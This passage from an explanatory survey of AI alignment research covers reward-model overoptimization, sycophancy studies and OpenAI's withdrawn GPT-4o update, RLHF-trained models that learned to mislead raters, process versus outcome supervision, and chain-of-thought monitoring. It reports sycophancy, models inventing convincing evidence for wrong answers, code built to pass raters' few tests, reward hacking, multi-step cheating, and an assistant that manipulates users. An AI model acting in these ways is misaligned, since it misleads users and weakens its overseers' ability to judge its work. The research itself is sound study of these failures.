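In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The constant α sets the size of the early gain, and β sets how fast errors in the proxy reduce it. (This β is not the penalty coefficient in InstructGPT's training.) With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

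Larger proxies and more comparison data both improved gold scores. A larger language model did not overoptimize more than a smaller one. The drift penalty was no better than stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings.

More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the true gain can be no larger than about

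**σ √( 2 min{ K, log(pM) } )**

Here K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality among possible answers and p is the fraction of those answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimization cannot raise this ceiling and may do harm. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100 million doubles the logarithm but raises the ceiling by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it fitted the results closely.

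Both experiments treat a reward model's score as the true measure of answer quality, so they cannot reveal mistakes that human raters make. If people rated the answers, their ratings could keep rising while the answers became less correct.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters a user who needs correcting, is the best-studied error of this kind. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologized and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer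 lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

To test whether human feedback was responsible, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They used these features to predict which answer the rater had preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points.

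Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning with the reward model for Claude 2. But when researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes and followed their suggestions less often. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training probably contributed to it.

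A harder test used 266 common misconceptions and persuasive answers that endorsed them. Claude 2's reward model scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the error, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. The researchers then generated 4,096 answers with a model prompted to be sycophantic and used the reward model to pick the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, it picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, while an ideal reward model that always preferred the truth would have done so about 25% of the time. Much of the sycophancy therefore came from the reward signal, which developers can improve. It is less clear how much collecting more ratings would help, since the crowdworkers also became less reliable on harder misconceptions.

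Later work found a weaker bias in the ratings. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated justified from unjustified agreement in three sets of human preferences. For each set, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which raters preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws raters from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right. But for false claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the choice of raters and the question they are asked matter a lot.

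A weak average preference for sycophantic answers can still produce a sycophantic model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the answers with the highest rewards. Optimization favors the highest-reward answers, so a small bias among them can affect the model more than the average preference over all pairs.

### The GPT-4o update

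In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, so sycophantic that the company withdrew the update within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's later, fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

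The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI explained that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The rollout finished on April 25. By April 27 the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback the next day.

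Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior plainly contradicted OpenAI's published specification for its models. OpenAI had written down the right goal, but it trained the model partly on user approval and relied partly on user approval when deciding to release it. The test was therefore likely to have the same bias as the training signal. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user tests look good.

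OpenAI's account shows that a company can make a model less safe by giving users more of what they approve of, and can at first mistake the result for an improvement. The account is not evidence that preference training always produces sycophancy, since the main reward signal had apparently been limiting it.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Newer models vary widely in how often they agree with users inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw unjustified agreement and sent them to 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. An AI grader judged the answers, and its judgments matched the majority view of human labelers in 92% of the cases the labelers checked.

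Every model showed more inappropriate agreement when the prompt included a short profile of the user, as it might in an assistant with memory. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Across the 14 models, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% with those who seemed most open to it.

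The lowest rates show that developers can nearly eliminate this kind of sycophancy, at least on a test of single messages. But the comparison does not show which part of training produced the low rates, and the companies may have used methods other than human feedback.

### Learning to convince raters

Wen and colleagues studied a more serious possibility, that RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose between two answers to questions about long stories and argue for its choice, and a similar-sized model to write programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of such arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

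They then hired 35 people to judge the story answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The raters had three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. Correctness barely improved after RLHF, but the raters approved more answers and made more mistakes. In the table, a false positive is a wrong answer that a rater judged correct.

| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' errors, before and after RLHF | False positives, before and after RLHF |
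|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the story model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests that raters wrote but failed the full set. Raters spent slightly more time on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become lazier.

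Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. The training program had cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left too little information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the story. Because the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, training could improve little besides how convincing the argument sounded.

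Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model, restoring the full stories, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 and having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem, with about a third of its prompts cut short.

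The original team argued that missing information is a realistic part of human evaluation. Raters do often lack the time to read a long source, and the experiment is useful evidence about what can happen when neither the model nor its judge can check the facts. But the paper did not mention these restrictions and presented its results as typical of standard practice. The size of the effect in a well-built system is unknown. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they see an important difference between feedback from paid raters and feedback from a product's users, as in the GPT-4o case.

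### Whether RLHF hides failures

One of AE Studio's critics had objected that RLHF only makes models look aligned, and others have since said the same. A 2026 forum post, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, accuses the company of optimizing models until their surface behavior looks right, with too little attention to why they behave that way. Its first example is the GPT-4o update. The author later told readers to discount most of the argument, after wrongly predicting that Claude would do better, and commenters disputed another of the examples. But the general worry does not depend on that post, because the faults that remain after training will tend to be the ones that raters miss.

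Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, accepts that some bad outputs look fine, but does not think this makes RLHF harmful. He argues that researchers can still train models without RLHF. They can also train a model with a weak overseer and check the results with a stronger one, which makes it much easier to produce and study realistic failures, such as a model misleading its overseer. Christiano also doubts that leaving obvious faults in place would force developers to find a deeper solution, since they would probably patch the faults in cruder ways or turn to RLHF later.

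The research mostly supports Christiano's view that studying these failures is valuable. Gao and colleagues used this combination of a weak overseer and a stronger check, and the work on sycophancy led to tests that developers can now run before a release. People also noticed the GPT-4o failure quickly, because the flattery was visible to millions of them.

The evidence is less reassuring about errors that users cannot see. Wen and colleagues tried to detect their RLHF-trained model's faulty programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than guessing, although a similar one had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The failure may have been well hidden, or the model may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong.

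The evidence indicates that RLHF makes models safer by reducing faults that raters can recognize and have been told to penalize. It does not show that RLHF makes models safe where raters cannot judge the work, and Casper and colleagues conclude that RLHF needs other, overlapping safeguards. Christiano's view is similar. He does not count every improvement to RLHF as progress in alignment, and one of the things he most wants to see is work on training models to answer correctly where human overseers cannot easily judge the results.

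## Rewarding each step of reasoning

Overseers who cannot judge a long answer as a whole may still be able to check it one step at a time. Process supervision relies on this by having people or programs give feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, rather than only on the final answer as in outcome supervision. In 2023 OpenAI reported that process supervision worked better than outcome supervision in mathematics, argued that it was also safer, and called the combination a negative alignment tax.

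### Scoring a solution step by step

Suppose a model solves the equation 5(x − 1) = 3x + 7 like this:

1. 5x − 5 = 3x + 7
2. 2x − 5 = 7
3. 2x = 2
4. x = 1

The third step is wrong. Adding 5 to both sides gives 2x = 12, so the answer should be x = 6. Under outcome supervision, a program compares 1 with 6 and marks the whole solution wrong. Under process supervision, a person approves the first two steps and marks the third as the first mistake, so the feedback also shows where the solution failed.

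Outcome supervision can also reward bad reasoning. If the model had written 2x = 8 in the third step and then subtracted 2 to get x = 6, its two mistakes would have cancelled out, and the program would have marked the solution correct.

A process reward model learns from step labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct. Developers usually multiply these probabilities to get a score for the whole solution:

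**score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ**

With invented probabilities, the faulty solution and a correct one might compare as follows.

| Step | Faulty solution | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.90 |

A system that had generated both solutions would return the second. One bad step gives the whole solution a low score, which suits mathematics. Multiplying the step probabilities also penalizes length, since a solution with twenty steps at 0.98 each scores 0.67. Some developers avoid this by using the lowest step probability as the score instead.

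### Similar answers, better reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. In the version that depended most on outcomes, the model wrote many solutions to each problem and learned from those that reached the right answer. In the process-based versions, it first learned to imitate solutions written by people. The team also paid annotators to mark the first major mistake in 1,560 of the model's solutions, and trained a process reward model on the resulting 9,856 step labels.

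The researchers measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of solutions with a correct answer that contain at least one wrong step. They cared about trace error because developers can easily filter out solutions with wrong answers, but not those with correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

| Training | Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
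|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

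The two approaches scored similarly on final answers but very differently on reasoning. One problem asked how many face masks someone uses every two days. A model trained only to get the right final answer correctly worked out that the person uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied to reach the correct answer of 12.

The last two rows complicate the case for step labels. The outcome reward model had learned only from final answers, yet using it led to about as few reasoning errors as using the process reward model. Uesato and colleagues found that its judgments of individual steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time, probably because recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer. Even a model that had seen only five human-written solutions, in its prompt, reached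 a trace error of 5.5% after reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model.

The researchers warned that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. The trace error rates are also imprecise, because they come from only 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if a step counted as wrong only when both raters said so, and 22.8% if one rater was enough. The 3.8% figure would range from 0.5% to 7.1% by the same two standards.

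Better reasoning had a practical benefit when the system could decline to answer. When it skipped the 30% of questions where the reward model was least confident, final-answer error fell to about a fifth for models trained on human solutions, but only to a third for the model trained on right answers. Uesato and colleagues suggested that a reward model's confidence is more reliable when the reasoning steps are sound.

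This is a modest result for process supervision, which led to fewer hidden mistakes with roughly no loss in performance. But it took more human effort, because a worked solution is hundreds of tokens long and a final answer is one to four.

### OpenAI's larger experiment

About six months later, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and the models were built from the GPT-4 base model. Labelers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

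Labelers mostly saw "convincing" wrong solutions, which reached a wrong final answer but scored highly under the current process reward model. The model must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each of these. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random did.

For the main test, a fixed generator model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. A reward model picked one solution per problem, and a program checked its final answer. The process reward model picked a solution with the correct final answer for 78.2% of the problems. It beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote, and its lead grew as the number of solutions per problem increased.

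OpenAI repeated the test with 100 solutions per problem on recent exam questions, which the models could not have seen in training. The questions came from the AP exams, which are for American high-school students taking college-level courses, and the AMC, a mathematics competition.

| Exam | Questions | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
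| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The outcome reward model did worse on the AP exams than majority voting, which simply takes the most common answer. The process reward model beat majority voting on all four tests, so its advantage does not depend on the outcome model's poor results.

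The two reward models had been trained on very different data. The outcome model's training set was ten times larger than PRM800K and did not overlap with it, and PRM800K consisted mainly of wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison, training small reward models on identical sets of solutions. The large process reward model provided labels in place of humans. One group of small models received a label for each step, another received the large model's single label for each whole solution, and a third received an automatic check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels performed best at every amount of data.

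The same experiment may explain why Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had found so little difference in final answers. A small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison they had made. Larger amounts of process supervision performed better than outcome supervision.

### What the negative tax measured

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax". OpenAI limited the claim to "at least in the math domain" when it announced the results in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023). Both the paper and the announcement acknowledged that nobody knew how far the results would generalize.

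OpenAI's comparison supports the capability half of the claim well. Its baseline was outcome supervision with the same number of solutions, which is a stricter test than comparing a finished assistant with a base model. But the two methods did not cost the same. A program can check the final answers in MATH for almost nothing, while PRM800K required people to read tens of thousands of solutions. In the terms of Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, process supervision had a negative performance tax and a positive development tax.

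The experiment also tested a narrower use of process supervision than the announcement suggests. OpenAI wrote that it had trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", but the team deliberately did not train the generator with reinforcement learning. The same generator wrote the solutions in both conditions, and the reward models only ranked the finished solutions. The results show that step labels produce a reward model that is better at judging mathematical solutions, but the experiment did not test how a generator would change if trained with that reward model.

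OpenAI argued that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, is likely to produce reasoning they can follow, and does not rely on outcomes as a stand-in for good behavior. Lightman and colleagues cited DeepMind's findings on trace errors as evidence, but graded the solutions their own system chose only by the final answer. They did not measure how often those solutions contained faulty steps, or whether the system was more honest or less harmful.

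In mathematics, it would be hard to separate an alignment benefit from a capability benefit, because users and overseers both want correct steps. Measuring an alignment benefit would have required a task where a model can do better by misbehaving.

### Reinforcement learning without step rewards

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a series of models that write out a long chain of thought before answering. In its essay on negative alignment taxes, AE Studio called o1 the strongest evidence to date that rewarding each step improves both capability and alignment, citing a fourfold improvement on a test of jailbreak resistance. A commenter replied that OpenAI's public documents neither confirmed nor denied that it had used process supervision, the method of rewarding each step. Without that information, o1's gains are not evidence for step rewards, because longer reasoning, outcome rewards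 or separate safety training could have produced them.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more detail, and it had not used step rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on DeepSeek-V3-Base. The first, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples. A program rewarded it for correct final answers, for code that passed tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound.

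The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares a model's answers to the same question with one another. For each question R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm gave answer *i* the weight

**Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)**

Suppose four answers earn a reward of 1 and the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. The weight applies to the whole answer, so a mistaken step in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the sound steps around it. Process supervision was meant to fix this problem.

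With the crude signal, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model also began to check its work and try alternatives. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, where a model scores highly on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computing and complicates training. DeepSeek thought process reward models were good at ranking finished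 answers and guiding a search, which is close to what OpenAI had tested, but that their advantages did not justify the overhead in large-scale reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek presented this as its own experience, not as proof that process reward models cannot work, and it gave no scores for a model trained with them. R1-Zero therefore shows that reasoning can improve greatly without step rewards, but not whether step rewards would have improved it further. Process supervision now has to outperform reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, a much stronger baseline than the outcome reward model of 2023.

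A DeepSeek experiment gives direct evidence of reward hacking, though with a different kind of reward model. For general questions, DeepSeek trained its second model, R1, partly on scores from a helpfulness model. When this training went on too long, the helpfulness reward kept rising while R1's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek limited preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary of each answer, so the result supports DeepSeek's general distrust of learned rewards more than its specific objection to judging reasoning steps.

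DeepSeek's work on R1 also includes a rare measurement of how making reasoning readable affects performance. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it hard to follow. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language, and it tested the effect on a smaller 7-billion-parameter model. With the reward, the model kept to one language. Its mathematics scores stayed about the same, but its coding scores fell slightly, whereas OpenAI had expected process supervision to provide both readable reasoning and better performance.

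The full models are harder to compare because DeepSeek also changed the data, the rewards and the mix of tasks between versions, so readability may explain only part of the differences between them, or none. An early version of R1, trained on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, scored only 59.0% on AIME. DeepSeek blamed the small number of examples, and later training raised the final model to 79.8%. On a Chinese mathematics competition, R1 scored 78.8% and the less readable R1-Zero scored 88.1%, though R1 was far better at following instructions.

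### Labels without people

Other researchers have tried hard to overcome DeepSeek's objection about labels. The most common automatic labeling method has a model finish a solution several times from a given step, and labels the step by how often the attempts reach the right answer. A competent model would nearly always reach x = 6 from the second step of the algebra example. From the faulty third step, it would usually continue to x = 1, but it might occasionally notice the error and correct it.

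These recoveries are a problem because the method measures how likely a model is to succeed from a step, not whether the step is correct. Alibaba's Qwen team found this while building its own process reward models. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran eight attempts from each step and counted the step as correct if any of them succeeded. Under that rule, a single lucky recovery turns a mistake into a positive example. Stricter rules did even worse. *R-PRM* (2025) cites the large amount of computing the method needs as another drawback.

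Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of labels in two tests. In the first, the process reward model picked the best of eight solutions, and a program graded the solutions by their final answers. In the second, ProcessBench, the model had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones.

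| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Correct answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgments | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three models ranked in opposite order on the two tests. The one trained on human labels was best at detecting mistakes but worst at picking answers. None of the three picked answers better than a majority vote of the eight solutions, which was right 66.2% of the time.

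Zhang and colleagues traced the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which they found were more common on harder problems. A good process reward model should give these solutions low scores, but the best-of-eight test penalizes it for doing so. When a solution had a correct answer but a wrong step, nearly all the publicly available models they examined found the wrong step less than half the time. Four of the models gave the final step the lowest score in over 40% of solutions. This suggests that the models, which developers had tuned on a test of outcomes, had drifted towards behaving like outcome reward models, judging the answer instead of the reasoning.

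To fix this, the team kept only the solutions where repeated attempts and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was. This discarded about 60% of the data and improved the result. Their final 72-billion-parameter process reward model picked correct answers 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for Qwen's outcome reward model of the same size. On ProcessBench, the process reward model scored 78.3 and the outcome reward model scored 38.9.

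The advantage here was less than half a point, compared with nine points on exam questions in OpenAI's experiment. This does not refute the 2023 result, because the experiments differ in the generator, the training data and the number of solutions to choose from, but it shows that a strong outcome reward model can pick answers nearly as well as one trained on step labels. The advantage in finding mistakes was much larger, although the outcome model was not designed to find them. In this case, step labels mostly added the ability to check reasoning, which is closer to the safety half of OpenAI's claim than to the capability half.

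Specialized training may not be the best way to get that ability. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench with only a prompt asking it to check each step. Ordinary software can also help. In *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, Zhou and Zhang (2025) had a language model translate each step into formal notation and check it with an algebra program and a logic solver. Their system needed no training and averaged 74.1, somewhat below Qwen's large process reward model overall but slightly above it on one set of olympiad problems.

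### Proofs and agents

Step-level checking has become more important for tasks that have no final answer to check. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case, since a proof is correct only if every step follows. DeepSeek returned to learned judges for DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. It trained a verifier to find flaws in proofs and grade them, then used the grades to reward a model that writes proofs. The verifier graded each proof as a whole, so this was not strictly process supervision, but the reward did depend on the quality of the reasoning.

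Newer work gets step labels from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write each step of a proof twice, once in ordinary mathematical English and once in Lean. The model did not see Lean's responses, so it could not correct its mistakes. If Lean rejected a step, a second model decided whether the mathematics was wrong or only the code. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labeled steps and no human labeling. A verifier trained on these proofs reads only the English.

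A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the Lean labels scored higher on four of five benchmarks than the same model trained for the same number of updates on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human labels. On IMO-GradingBench, which uses proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, accuracy was 66.4% with the Lean labels and 57.0% with PRM800K. PRM800K did better on ProcessBench, where most problems have a short final answer, by 83.0 to 74.9. Training the same model only to get final answers right did not make it better at checking proofs.

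The automatic labels are very noisy. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 examine a sample without seeing the labels. In the two most common classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 steps labeled as wrong to be sound. Large general models also still led on most of the benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4% on the olympiad proofs with only a prompt.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, a step is an action, and its correctness is often unclear until later. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) avoids a learned judge by having software check whatever it can at each step, such as whether a tool exists and whether the request to it has the right form. A correctly formed request can still be unwise or harmful. The method searches for a program that combines small operations with calls to a language model, and leaves the language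 model's parameters unchanged. With models of about 30 billion parameters, it beat reinforcement learning by an average of 27.8 points on a coding benchmark and a customer-service benchmark. Bhat, who works at the company that developed the method, restricts it to tasks whose intermediate results a program can check.

Step-level feedback therefore serves mainly to rank solutions, guide searches, find errors in proofs and check agents' actions. DeepSeek, the best-documented case of large-scale training for general reasoning, based its rewards on outcomes. Most leading laboratories do not publish enough about their rewards to show whether they do the same.

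### Whether step rewards make models safer

The strongest safety argument for process supervision concerns agents that act in the world. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximize its users' total satisfaction over many conversations. It could score well by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Developers could penalize this only when they recognized it. If people instead rate each action itself, and later satisfaction doesn't affect the reward for earlier actions, training would not encourage this manipulation, though the assistant might still influence its users.

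The argument is about what people judge and when, so it does not require them to see everything the model computes. Critics consider this a weakness, because a hidden process produces each written step and approving the step gives no assurance about that process. Training could also teach a model to write steps that look better to reviewers than they are, as Wen and colleagues found with whole answers. Defenders accept this, but think a model that writes such steps is less dangerous than one rewarded for whatever it achieves in the world by means nobody noticed. How far a written chain of thought reflects a model's actual reasoning is a separate problem, and it affects every method that depends on reading one.

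Outside mathematics, process supervision could well produce less capable systems than rewarding results would. It requires people to understand a step well enough to judge it before they see its results. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where developers can reward a layout for its size and power consumption, but only an expert could judge each design decision. A system that may take only steps its reviewers understand and approve cannot learn from surprising successes. Some critics expect the resulting loss of performance to be enormous for very capable agents.

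A negative tax is most likely where the safety benefit is smallest, which makes mathematics awkward evidence for the claim. Wrong steps in mathematics usually lead to wrong answers, so penalizing them improves the score. In other work, misconduct can improve the score, as when manipulation raises user ratings. Process supervision would do the most for safety in those cases, but preventing the misconduct would also lower measured performance.

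Few studies have directly tested the safety benefit. For reasoning in language, Uesato and colleagues came closest in 2022 when they measured trace errors, but those errors were honest mistakes in school arithmetic. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) covers benchmarks for process reward models in mathematics, logic, medicine and code. These benchmarks measure whether a model can find faulty steps, not whether step rewards make a model less deceptive or manipulative.

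In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers tested a method called MONA, which is closer to the argument about manipulation. It rewards each of an agent's actions according to an overseer's judgment of where that action will lead, and ignores what happens afterwards. In a few small, artificial tasks, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to cheat in ways that took several steps to set up, while agents trained with MONA did not.

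## Reasoning that people can read

Overseers can check a model's steps only if the model writes them down. Researchers introduced the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, because it raised scores. The proposal to oversee models by reading it came later. Developers therefore needed no safety argument to adopt the method, but it is unclear how long its safety benefit will last.

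### From higher scores to oversight

In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained language models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad". One task was to calculate the value of a polynomial. A model trained to answer directly was right 32% of the time, compared with 51% for one trained to write out the working first.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues, also at Google, got a bigger improvement without any training. They put eight solved problems in the prompt with the reasoning written out, and the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM went from 18% to 57% on the GSM8K math problems. To test whether the gain came only from the extra computing, they had a model write a row of dots instead of reasoning. The dots did not help, so the content of the text mattered. Kojima, Gu and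 colleagues then showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that the solved problems were optional. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the score of an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 from 18% to 79% on a set of arithmetic problems.

Wei and colleagues mentioned in passing that the text suggests how a model may have reached its answer, but left open how well it matches the model's actual computation. In August 2022 the alignment researcher Tamera Lanham based a safety proposal on this idea, *Externalized reasoning oversight*. Developers would get models to do as much of their thinking as possible in text, make sure the text determined what the models did, and check it for signs of deception.

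OpenAI combined the two uses in o1. Its announcement of the model in September 2024 was mainly about capability. On the AIME mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of problems in a single attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also wrote that a hidden chain of thought could let it "read the mind" of a model, assuming the text was faithful and legible. For this to work, it said, it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users. It gave this and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the raw text from users. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls seeing the first convincing results in mid-2023 and spending that night at the office with a colleague, thinking about how to alert people that machines smarter than them were coming.

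By July 2025 the safety argument had support across the industry. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the readable chain of thought a new and fragile opportunity. About forty researchers wrote it, including Pachocki and others from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), they asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results, and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

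### Why the same text can help with both

A language model produces one token at a time, passing information through a fixed number of layers for each one. The number of layers, called the model's depth, limits how far it can think before producing each token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the chain of thought to the working a person jots down during a hard math problem.

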